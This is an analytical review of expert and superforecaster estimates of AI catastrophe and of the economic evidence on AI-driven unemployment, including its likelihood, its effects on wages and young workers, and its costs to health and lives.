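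The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place between June and October 2022. Its organisers brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, asked them for forecasts, and then had them argue with one another in teams and revise their answers. It asked about engineered pathogens separately from AI, and used the same definition of catastrophe as the 2026 panel. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

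| | Experts on the danger | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament as putting the probability of extinction from AI at roughly 3%. That was the experts' forecast, and the superforecasters' was about an eighth as high. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but their forecasts barely converged. The pathogen forecasts cover any deliberately altered microbe, whether or not AI was used to make it.

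### Why the numbers are so far apart

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with earlier forecasts that put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, and point out that their own definition required only a million deaths rather than 800 million. That must explain much of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's smaller event requires only 50 deaths and counts any kind of AI failure. Its median expert gave that event a 62% chance by 2050, and a one in four chance of coming by 2031 if it came at all, which together imply roughly 16% by 2031. The experts in the Delphi study gave a higher figure, 21%, to weapons and cyberattacks alone, for a slightly shorter period.

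Some of the remaining gap may arise because the Delphi figures are means and the institute's are medians. If nine experts give a catastrophe a 1% chance and a tenth gives it 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most sharply about how many points to put on "catastrophic", so a few very worried people could have pulled the averages up. Using a mean is reasonable, because the worried minority may know something, but it isn't directly comparable to a median.

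Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters answered identical questions about AI, and the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe was nearly six times higher. People who think a technology is very dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying it, and the Delphi study added to this selection effect by letting people nominate themselves. For the institute's smaller event, however, superforecasters gave a higher probability (70%) than experts (62%), while the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters seem to agree fairly well that AI will do serious damage, but disagree about whether the damage could be enormous.

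Forecasts can look closer than they are when they cover different lengths of time. The Oxford respondents gave a 30% chance to an engineered pandemic with a million deaths, but over 92 years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 2% for any five years, a tenth of the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks. The Delphi figure also covers five years, but it includes every other kind of weapon, hacking and purely financial losses. The yearly risk is unlikely to be constant, and most of the Oxford respondents probably expected it to grow as biotechnology improved.

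### The case for using these numbers, and the case against

A government dividing a budget between vaccine factories and retraining schemes is acting on some view of the probabilities, even if it never writes them down. A published forecast at least lets others see and criticise that view. The experts also know things that outsiders don't, such as how hard it is to turn a list of instructions into a working weapon. A forecast can also be useful without being precise. The superforecasters in the tournament were more sceptical than the experts, but they still gave a 0.8% chance to an engineered pathogen that kills at least 800 million people. That implies an expected loss of at least 6.4 million lives by 2100, or about 80,000 a year, while the experts' 3% implies at least 24 million. Either figure would justify substantial spending on prevention.

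MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that under most established frameworks for managing risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and would trigger compulsory protections. The researchers add that the averages from their Delphi study agree with forecasting websites to within a factor of ten. That is a loose standard, because if the true figure for weapons and cyberattacks were a tenth of the 21% average, it would be well below the 10% threshold. The frameworks they cite include rules for dams, where a catastrophe is fairly well defined. Such rules are harder to apply when "catastrophe" may mean either a million deaths or a few bad years of cybercrime.

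Nobody has been able to check whether people can make this kind of forecast, which is the strongest objection to relying on them. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, mostly about politics and economics, and the longer-range forecasts can't be scored until 2100. Early results on AI are not encouraging for either superforecasters or experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. One expert in the Delphi study wrote in autumn 2025 that we could "conservatively" expect AI to complete tasks of 40 to 80 hours by 2030. A year later, the best models could complete tasks at the lower end of that range about half the time, though the expert had meant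 completing them reliably.

Both groups of forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, but the experts did so by less. That is a reason to give the experts' higher numbers some weight and not to treat the superforecasters as neutral. However, underestimating AI's abilities does not necessarily mean underestimating its harms, since defences may improve as well.

The Delphi experts may also have used rules of thumb. One of them asked how much bias came from lowering estimates by a round number, such as 5 or 10 points, to account for mitigations. With mitigations, the average severity rating for each of the 24 risks fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. That range is surprisingly narrow for risks as different as toxic content, data-centre pollution and biological weapons, and would probably have been wider if the experts had thought hard about how far each one could be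 prevented.

Peter Slattery, who helped run the study, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the researchers were identifying things that experts think deserve attention now, not saying that any of them would definitely happen. The results can be used that way, but they can't be used to rank the four harms, because different people rated each category, one harm is missing, and none of the other three has a category to itself. The tournament's pathogen forecasts are better suited to this comparison because they concern one clearly defined event. The experts and superforecasters give a range, and a welfare model can use both ends of it, but the range doesn't measure the risk that AI adds.

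### Which harms have a usable forecast

| Harm | Closest forecast | What the forecast covers | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | 11% by 2030, with mitigations (Saeri and colleagues) | Inequality and worse jobs as well as job loss; $100 billion in losses is enough | No |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% to 3% by 2100 (2022 tournament) | More than a tenth of humanity killed, with or without help from AI | Yes, as a rough range for the very worst cases |
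| Molecular nanotechnology | 25% for weapons and 5% for an accident, by 2100 (2008 Oxford survey) | At least a million deaths, with or without help from AI | Only as a record of opinion in 2008 |
| Mental health crises | No probability; overreliance ranked 20th of 24 by severity (Saeri and colleagues) | Every kind of excessive trust in AI, on a scale with no psychological harm | No |

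## Mass unemployment: the argument and the labour-market evidence

The expert surveys give no usable probability for mass unemployment, since even the Delphi study's 11% covers inequality too. Any estimate has to start from the argument and from what has happened to jobs since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Four years later, the US unemployment rate was 4.0%, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). A ten-point rise would take it to 14% and put about 17 million more people out of work. In the past century, US unemployment has risen that far and stayed there for years only once, in the Great Depression. It also rose by more than ten points in the spring of 2020 but was below 7% by the end of that year.

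The argument that AI could cause another lasting rise has four premises:

- AI can do most of the tasks that people are paid to do.
- It does them more cheaply than people.
- Firms adopt it faster than workers can move to other jobs.
- Too few new tasks appear that need people.

### The task model

Economists often analyse automation with a model developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Ruan reviews in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). The model treats a job as a bundle of tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. Automation then affects the demand for workers in three ways. People lose the tasks that the machine takes over (displacement). The product gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it, which creates more work in the remaining tasks (productivity). New tasks may also appear (reinstatement).

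Suppose a country has 100 translators, who spend half their time drafting and half checking drafts and dealing with clients. AI takes over the drafting. If customers want as much translation as before, 50 translators can do the remaining work and the other 50 lose their jobs. But translation now costs less. If customers order 50% more of it, the checking and client work needs 75 people. If another 15 find work in a new task, such as testing translation software for hospitals, the industry loses 10 jobs rather than 50.

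In general, an industry that starts with *N* workers ends up with

*N* × (1 − *a*) × *D* + *R*

workers, where *a* is the share of the work that AI takes over, *D* is the new level of output divided by the old one, and *R* is the number of people in new tasks. In the example, 100 × 0.5 × 1.5 + 15 = 90.

If AI does half the work and no new tasks appear, output has to double to keep everyone employed. It has to grow tenfold if AI does 90% of the work, and a hundredfold if AI does 99%. Customers would not want a hundred times as much translation, for example. They would spend some of their savings on other things, which would create jobs elsewhere, but not many if AI does most of that work too. Cheaper products therefore protect jobs fairly well when automation is partial, but badly when it is nearly complete.

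### Objections to the premises, and replies

The evidence that AI can do most paid tasks comes mainly from computer work rather than manual jobs such as nursing, plumbing and cooking. Even in offices, AI has mostly made people faster. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports that in experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in AI models cut task time by 8%. It puts the share of tasks exposed to AI at only 19.9%, but that figure comes from a 2023 estimate, made when AI agents could not yet work on their own for long. AI could also cause mass unemployment without doing most tasks in the economy. The United States has about 32 million white-collar jobs, according to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). If slightly more than half of those jobs disappeared and nothing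 replaced them, 17 million people would be out of work. AI would have to do whole office jobs for that to happen, and none of the models that Epoch AI tried in late 2026 met its standard for an employee.

Running an AI model costs very little compared with a professional's salary, but employers also pay for checking and for mistakes. Suppose a task costs $200 when a person does it and $5 when an agent does. Checking the agent's work takes $60 of someone's time, and a person has to redo the task whenever the agent fails. If the agent fails half the time, the average cost is $165, and the employer saves $35. If it fails 80% of the time, the average cost is $225, and the person is cheaper. This objection to replacing people with AI is strong for work where a mistake could kill someone or lead to a lawsuit. It gets weaker for most other work as models improve, because better agents fail less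 often and need less checking.

Earlier technologies give good reason to doubt that firms will adopt AI faster than workers can move to new jobs. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that productivity often dips after a new technology arrives, because firms first have to reorganise their work around it. Goldman Sachs estimates that 25% of US business establishments use AI, only 0.4 percentage points more than in its previous estimate. Speed matters because the number of people out of work at any time is roughly the number who lose their jobs each year multiplied by the years each takes to find another. If AI displaced 1.5 million people a year and each found a job within six months, 750,000 would be out of work at any time, less than 0.5% of the labour force. For 17 million to be out of work, AI would have to displace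 8.5 million people a year and keep each out of work for two years.

But the job losses may not come at a steady pace. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports that Goldman's economists expect that a recession would speed up automation, as it did with earlier technologies, because firms with falling sales look for ways to cut labour costs. Workers who lose their jobs may also take a long time to find new ones. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study of US jobs, estimate that only about one in seven of the workers who need a new occupation could move with little or no retraining. About 85% of growing jobs require a licence, certificate or similar credential.

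The main objection to the premise about new tasks is that people have always found new things to do after earlier waves of automation. Ramírez and colleagues expect the US economy to create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, many of them in healthcare, construction and management. The reply is that earlier machines were good at a few things and left the rest to people, whereas an AI system that could learn a new task as quickly as a person could do the new tasks too. This reply works only for AI much more general than today's, and even then some customers would prefer a human carer or teacher. Governments could also pay for such work, so whether there are enough new tasks for people depends partly on politics. Irwin and Brown report a proposal from Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, to spend revenue from AI on jobs in caregiving, education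 and public services.

### When wages rise, stagnate or collapse

If AI does more of the work, people's pay depends on whether employers still need them alongside it. Growiec and colleagues treat the total amount of thinking work in an economy, *S*, as a mixture of human work, *H*, and AI. They give this as an example:

*S* = [*βH*^ω + (1 − *β*)*AI*^ω]^(1/ω)

Here *β* is the weight of human work in the mixture, and *ω* measures how easily AI can replace that work. AI is a tool that is useless without people if *ω* is below 0, but it can do the work alone if *ω* is above 0.

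Suppose *β* is 0.5, the amount of AI grows to 100 times the amount of human work, and people and AI are each paid according to their contribution. If ω is −1, people receive 99% of what firms spend on thinking work, because human work is scarce. If ω is 0.5, they receive about 9%. A smaller share doesn't always mean lower pay, because the total may be much larger. But Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots.

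Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the path to that point in 2024. In their model, AI takes over increasingly complex tasks while firms keep investing in equipment and buildings. Wages rise if investment outpaces automation, because each person has more equipment to work with. They stagnate if the two roughly cancel out. They can fall if automation outpaces investment, because displaced people crowd into the remaining tasks. They collapse if AI takes over the last tasks that only people could do. Wages can rise forever only if there are always enough tasks too complex for AI.

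In Restrepo's 2025 model of an economy where computers can do everything, people can still work, but their pay settles at the cost of the computing power that would do the same job. If the computing power to do an accountant's job cost $3,000 a year, no employer would pay a human accountant much more. Society as a whole could still be very rich. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario in which wages collapse while output grows by 18% a year, compared with about 2% today.

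None of these wage scenarios requires unemployment, because in simple models wages fall until everyone who wants a job has one. Unemployment occurs when something stops wages from falling that far. A full-time job at the US federal minimum wage pays about $15,000 a year, so an employer couldn't legally hire the $3,000 accountant full time. Many people would also refuse to work for so little, particularly if they had savings or benefits. Growiec and colleagues say the effect on unemployment depends on progress in robotics and on how willing people are to work for low pay. The same advance in AI could therefore cause mass unemployment in a country with a high minimum wage and a collapse in pay in a country without one.

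### Losing work without counting as unemployed

The unemployment rate counts as unemployed only people who have no job and are looking for one. If a labour force of 170 million includes 6.8 million unemployed people, the rate is 4%. If ten million workers then lost their jobs and gave up looking, the labour force would shrink to 160 million and the rate would rise only to 4.25%. Economists therefore also watch the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

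Firms can also cut staff by not hiring. People who never get a first job are not counted in layoffs, and some of them stay in education or live with their parents without looking for work. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* finds that employment among young people in these occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight from outside the labour force into a job. It infers only a slight effect on total unemployment so far. Freelancers can also lose work without being laid off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* reports that advertisements for writing and coding work on one large platform fell by 21% relative to those for manual work within months of ChatGPT's release.

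People may also keep their jobs but earn less. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They identified the jobs where AI was heavily used from records of what people ask Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth in those jobs was 6.7% lower than they would otherwise have expected, but they detected no change in employment. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

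The drop was largest among the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and there was no significant effect on top earners. That's an odd pattern for a technology that is best at professional work. Low-paid workers had also won unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, so their wage growth might have slowed anyway. The study is weak evidence that AI has lowered wages, but it is a reason to keep watching them.

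### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on employment, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It follows firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups ranked by exposure, meaning how far language models could help with or take over their tasks.

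Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

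The shortfall came from less hiring rather than more departures. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and other jobs. This conflicts with what Edlich and Slok found, though ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and overtime.

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google, blame interest rates instead. Their *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) examines 238 million US job advertisements. Advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared and just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply. Nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganised their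 work around a chatbot.

They also argue that the focus on ages 22 to 25 is misleading. Suppose a profession has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. A year later it has no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter, while the older groups have stayed the same size because younger workers have aged into them. A hiring freeze that affects everyone can therefore appear to affect only the young. In the advertisements, junior and senior vacancies fell roughly in parallel.

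Google sells AI, but the objection about timing is still a good one. It applies better to 2022 and 2023 than to later years, because the shortfall kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate of the relative fall for the most exposed jobs barely changed, from 17.9% to 17.8%. *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses government records and reports a 12% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries over ten quarters. It attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates. The argument about the hiring freeze shows that older workers may also have been affected, but not what caused the freeze.

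Brynjolfsson and colleagues report other weaknesses in their evidence. When they compared only occupations with similar shares of graduates, the relative fall halved, from 18% to 9%. That could mean something else has hurt graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean AI replaces the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of the 30-point fall in their relative position since mid-2020 just reversed that boom.

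The size of the national gap is even less certain. A large national survey shows a gap of 2.2 points between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's figures for the same period show a gap of 13.2 points. Research in Denmark that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite found no measurable effect of AI on earnings or hours.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, though nobody can yet say how much of the shortfall it explains. Even if AI explains the whole shortfall, the effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed jobs in 2022, so a 19% shortfall among those workers comes to about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

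Young people's unemployment rate has risen more noticeably. Among Americans aged 20 to 24, it rose from 5.5% in spring 2023 to 8.2% in December 2025, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). CIO Dive reports that economists attributed about a third of the rise among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills.

### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

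The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar jobs, for workers of all ages, to the present. They found 1.5 million fewer jobs than the trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that firms never hired the missing workers. They warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

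The shortfall is about 4.5% of the predicted number of jobs, so assuming a slightly slower trend would remove much of it. The 1.5 million are also jobs rather than people, and many of the people who would have held them now work elsewhere. If all of them were unemployed, they would add about 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that employers attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than one million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The total is 1.2% of the 17 million additional people who would be out of work if the unemployment rate rose by ten percentage points.

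The count could be too low, because it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when workers leave. It could also be too high, because some announced cuts never happen and employers may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. When the payments company Block said in February 2026 that it was cutting more than 4,000 jobs because of AI, its share price rose 24%, according to ABC Money's *How AI Is Quietly Eliminating 10,000 White-Collar Jobs a Month* (2026).

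A separate count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, shows how erratic such announcements are. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's ability to do office work didn't fall and rise with these numbers, so they depend a lot on when firms announce cuts and what reasons they choose to give.

Employer surveys avoid some of these problems because they include firms that made no announcement. The OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries and published the results on 1 December 2026. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms not using it, and that 39% of firms using AI had added staff. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so this doesn't prove that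 AI creates jobs. But only 9% of the AI-using firms that had cut staff said AI played an important part.

Some occupations have done much worse. US employment of customer service representatives fell by about 130,000, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, as Boesler reports in *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*. Goldman estimates that employment in American call centres is 39% below its earlier trend. In the task model, employment falls like this when neither extra demand nor new tasks within the industry make up for displacement. The low national unemployment rate suggests that most of the people affected have found other work or stopped looking.

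### Forecasts of job loss

In the best-known forecast, made in May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The upper part of that range would be mass unemployment if it lasted. Eighteen months after the forecast, unemployment is 4.0%, and the clearest sign of trouble is the 19% shortfall among young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

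Amodei's forecast runs to May 2030. The shortfall grew by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030. That would be a serious loss of opportunity for young people, but still less than half. For Amodei to be right, the shortfall would have to grow much faster. That is possible, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling every few months, but so far the shortfall has grown much more slowly than AI's abilities.

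Other forecasters expect a large but slower change. Goldman's economists predict that AI will displace about 15 million US workers, or 9%, over ten years, up from an earlier estimate of 6% to 7%. Ramírez and colleagues expect about 11 million workers to need a new occupation over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. The table compares the 17 million with these forecasts and with the counts of past losses.

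| Figure | Number | As a share of 17 million | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs count | 208,000 | 1.2% | Layoffs that employers blamed on AI over three and a half years |
| Burning Glass gap | 1.5 million | 9% | White-collar jobs missing compared with the earlier trend |
| McKinsey forecast | 11 million | 65% | Workers who may need a new occupation within a decade |
| Goldman Sachs forecast | 15 million | 88% | Workers whom AI displaces over ten years |

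Even if none of the 15 million workers Goldman expects to lose their jobs found another, unemployment would rise by slightly less than ten percentage points. Goldman expects most of them to move to other work. Mass unemployment would follow only if its forecast of job losses were far too low or its assumption about finding new work were badly wrong.

Forecasts of economic growth vary much more. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* estimates a 20% gain in US productivity over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by the expected gain on each (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%). Acemoglu's estimates average about 1.25% over the same period. An economy growing at 18% a year would be more than five times as large after ten years. These forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon.

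The most thorough survey of such views is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues published in March 2026. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with good track records and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance a great deal by 2030, but also expected annual economic growth of only 2.5% and a small fall in labour force participation, of the size that population ageing alone would cause.

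The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*. In that scenario, AI does years of research in days and can run a company as well as a good chief executive. Their forecasts for it, reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), have unemployment rising from about 4% to 6% by 2030 and staying there until 2050, only a fifth of the way to mass unemployment. Participation would fall from 62.6% of adults in 2025 to 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, so the economists expect people to leave the labour force rather than search for work for years. Participation would fall even if progress were slow, to 59.2% in 2050, according to HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Rapid progress therefore accounts for only about four points of the fall.

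These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the scenario they describe. If AI and robots surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, employers would have little reason to keep 94% of the labour force in work at anything like their present pay. The economists may expect firms to take decades to use what AI can do. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that labour would not be fully automated until 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time it takes to put AI to use across the economy.

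The economists may also have doubted the scenario they were answering questions about, which would make their forecasts too mild. They were unsure how far participation would fall under rapid progress, and the 10th to 90th percentile range of their forecasts for 2050 runs from 45.5% to 61%. At the bottom of that range, the share of adults in the labour force would be more than a quarter below its present level, and most of the people who had left would not appear in the unemployment rate.

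## What mass unemployment would cost in income, health and lives

The evidence on how bad mass unemployment would be is much better than the evidence on how likely it is, because researchers have followed laid-off workers for decades. But none of those workers lost their jobs to AI, and most past waves of unemployment came with a shrinking economy, which a wave caused by AI might not.

### What happens to people who lose their jobs

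*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched Pennsylvania wage records to federal death records through 2006. It studied 21,573 men who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. Between 1980 and 1986, 7,256 of them left in mass layoffs, meaning that the firm's workforce had fallen at least 30% below its peak. In the year after the layoff, their death rate was 50% to 100% higher than it would otherwise have been. Twenty years later it was still 10% to 15% higher. If that gap lasts for life, a man who loses his job at 40 dies 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average.

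Sick people are more likely to lose their jobs, which could produce the same pattern even if job loss harmed nobody. Studying mass layoffs avoids much of this problem, because one worker's illness doesn't cause a firm to shrink by a third. Sullivan and von Wachter also compared all the men at shrinking firms, including those who stayed, with similar men at stable firms. This comparison gave a broadly similar result, and managers' choices about whom to dismiss couldn't affect it.

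The men's pay fell by about 40% at first and was still about 15% lower a decade later. Their lifetime earnings losses were worth about $200,000 per man. Sullivan and von Wachter valued the loss of life expectancy at another $100,000 per man, using a value of a statistical life of $5 million, which is low by current standards. Most people who lose a job lose less than these men did, because these men had been with their employers for a long time, nearly two-thirds of them had worked in steel or other heavy manufacturing, and Pennsylvania was in a severe recession.

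Unemployment also damages mental health. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser's meta-analysis, *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009), combined 237 studies that compared people at one moment and 87 that followed them over time. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems such as depression or anxiety, compared with 16% of people in work. Job loss probably causes only part of this gap, since distressed people also find it harder to get and keep a job. If it caused the whole gap, 17 million more unemployed Americans would mean about three million more people with such problems. In a meta-analysis of 54 studies described in *The Role of Unemployment, Financial Hardship, and Economic Recession on Suicidal Behaviors*, the odds of suicide were 1.87 times as high among unemployed people, but job loss probably causes only part of that difference too.

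People get used to unemployment only partly. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years for *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004). Life satisfaction dropped sharply when people lost their jobs, then partly recovered, but on average it didn't return to its old level even after they found new work. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to becoming unemployed again.

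### Why fewer people died in the Great Depression

Death rates fell during the worst depression in American history, although these results suggest they should have soared. Unemployment reached 23%, according to Scientific American's *When the Economy Is in the Red*. In *Life and death during the Great Depression*, Tapia Granados and Diez Roux (2009) compared death rates with economic growth from 1920 to 1940. They found that between 1930 and 1933 death rates fell at almost every age and life expectancy rose by several years. Deaths tended to peak in boom years, such as 1923, 1926 and 1929.

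Suicide was the exception, rising by 22.8% between 1928 and 1932, according to *Can we expect an increased suicide rate due to Covid-19?* But suicides made up less than 2% of deaths, so the increase added less than 0.4% to the total, and a small fall in deaths from other causes outweighed it. Psychiatric News lists some likely reasons for such a fall: in booms, people smoke and drink more, sleep less and breathe dirtier air, and more of them die on the roads.

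The Depression probably improved health less than these figures suggest. Life expectancy had already been rising for decades, and counting from 1929 exaggerates the gain because men's life expectancy was a year lower then than in 1927. Bruckner, Ima and colleagues (2018), in *Race and life expectancy in the United States in the Great Depression*, projected the 1900 to 1929 trend forward and found that the whole population's gain was within the expected range. Only nonwhite Americans did better than the trend, perhaps because fewer Black people were leaving the South. The safer conclusion is that four years of extreme unemployment didn't visibly interrupt the long decline in death rates.

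More recent data show a real fall in death rates when unemployment rises. *Lives Versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compared 741 local areas of the United States that the recession of 2007 to 2009 hit to different degrees. Each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered an area's death rate by 0.5%. People aged 65 or over, few of whom had jobs, accounted for about three-quarters of the deaths avoided. Cleaner air explains at least a fifth of the fall and possibly all of it.

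Job loss can therefore kill people even while a recession lowers the total number of deaths. In a hypothetical city of a million people, half are in the labour force and 9,000 die each year. A one-percentage-point rise in unemployment puts 5,000 people out of work. If 15 of them would have died that year anyway and job loss doubles their risk, 15 more people die. If the city's death rate still falls by 0.5%, there are 45 fewer deaths overall, which means that cleaner air and the slump's other side effects must have saved 60 people, most of them old. Timing is also part of the explanation, because much of the harm that Sullivan and von Wachter found came many years after the layoffs.

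Some job losses raise the death rate of a whole area. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026), in *Trading Goods for Lives*, studied places that lost work to Mexican and Chinese imports. When imports lowered the share of adults in work by one percentage point, the death rate rose by about 1.5%, whereas the same fall in a recession lowered the death rate by about 0.5%. The difference depended on manufacturing, since losing factory jobs raised death rates and losing other jobs lowered them, even within the 2007 to 2009 recession. The researchers offer only tentative explanations for this pattern.

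### How far the past is a guide to AI

AI mainly threatens office work, and the manufacturing pattern is only weak evidence that losing those jobs would reduce deaths. Much of the benefit of a recession seems to come from the economy shrinking, but if AI puts people out of work while output rises, power stations and lorries will run as much as before. The people who lose their jobs would still be harmed, without the cleaner air that helps their elderly neighbours in a recession.

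In *Is there a link between all-cause mortality and economic fluctuations?*, Dadgar and Norström (2021) used data from 21 rich countries between 1960 and 2018 and found that economic growth lowered death rates in the long term. Growth would also make it easier to replace lost pay. Replacing the pay of 17 million people who had each earned $60,000 would take about $1 trillion a year, or roughly 3% of US output. In an ordinary slump, a government has to find that money while the economy shrinks. If AI made the economy 10% larger, the government could replace the lost pay with about a third of the gain, provided it was willing to tax the people who received the gain.

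Several findings suggest that replacing income would save lives. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower pay could account for 50% to 75% of the lasting rise in death rates after job loss, and less steady pay for about another 20%. Men who lost their jobs after 60, near the age for pensions and public health insurance, had almost no lasting rise. Suicides rose by 39% in Japan and 45% in South Korea during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, but later analyses found that the 2008 recession had little effect on American suicides. *The Recent Rise of Suicide Mortality in the United States* notes that welfare programmes can weaken the link between recessions and suicide.

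But the 50% to 75% is more likely to be too high than too low. A man who becomes depressed after a layoff may earn less and die sooner because of the depression, and money wouldn't necessarily cure it. Finkelstein and colleagues describe the evidence that income itself affects death rates as limited and mixed. Results are also mixed in Europe, where benefits are usually more generous and health care is universal. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study in which men died at a higher rate for up to four years after their workplaces closed, and a Finnish study that found no such effect.

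### A model in which nobody replaces the income

Unemployment can also hurt people who keep their jobs, because those who lose theirs spend less. A team led from the University of Sydney has modelled this danger. Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2024), in *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, used a system dynamics model, which tracks how quantities build up and drain away over time, like water in connected tanks. Theirs has four such quantities:

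- the population
- the number of people who are unemployed or have fewer hours than they want
- the rate at which people fall into that group
- the amount of capital (equipment, buildings and software) per worker

The researchers set up the model with Australian data and ran it to 2050. Capital per worker has grown by about 1.8% a year in Australia, and they asked what would happen if AI raised that rate. The table gives the median results for 2050, compared with those at 1.8% growth.

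| Yearly growth in capital per worker | People short of work | Disposable income per person | What that income can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +37% | −13% | −8% |
| 7% | +98% | −26% | −21% |
| 10% | +137% | −32% | −28% |

If AI replaced a quarter of all work, the economy would have to create jobs almost 11 times as fast as it does now to keep purchasing power from falling over 20 years.

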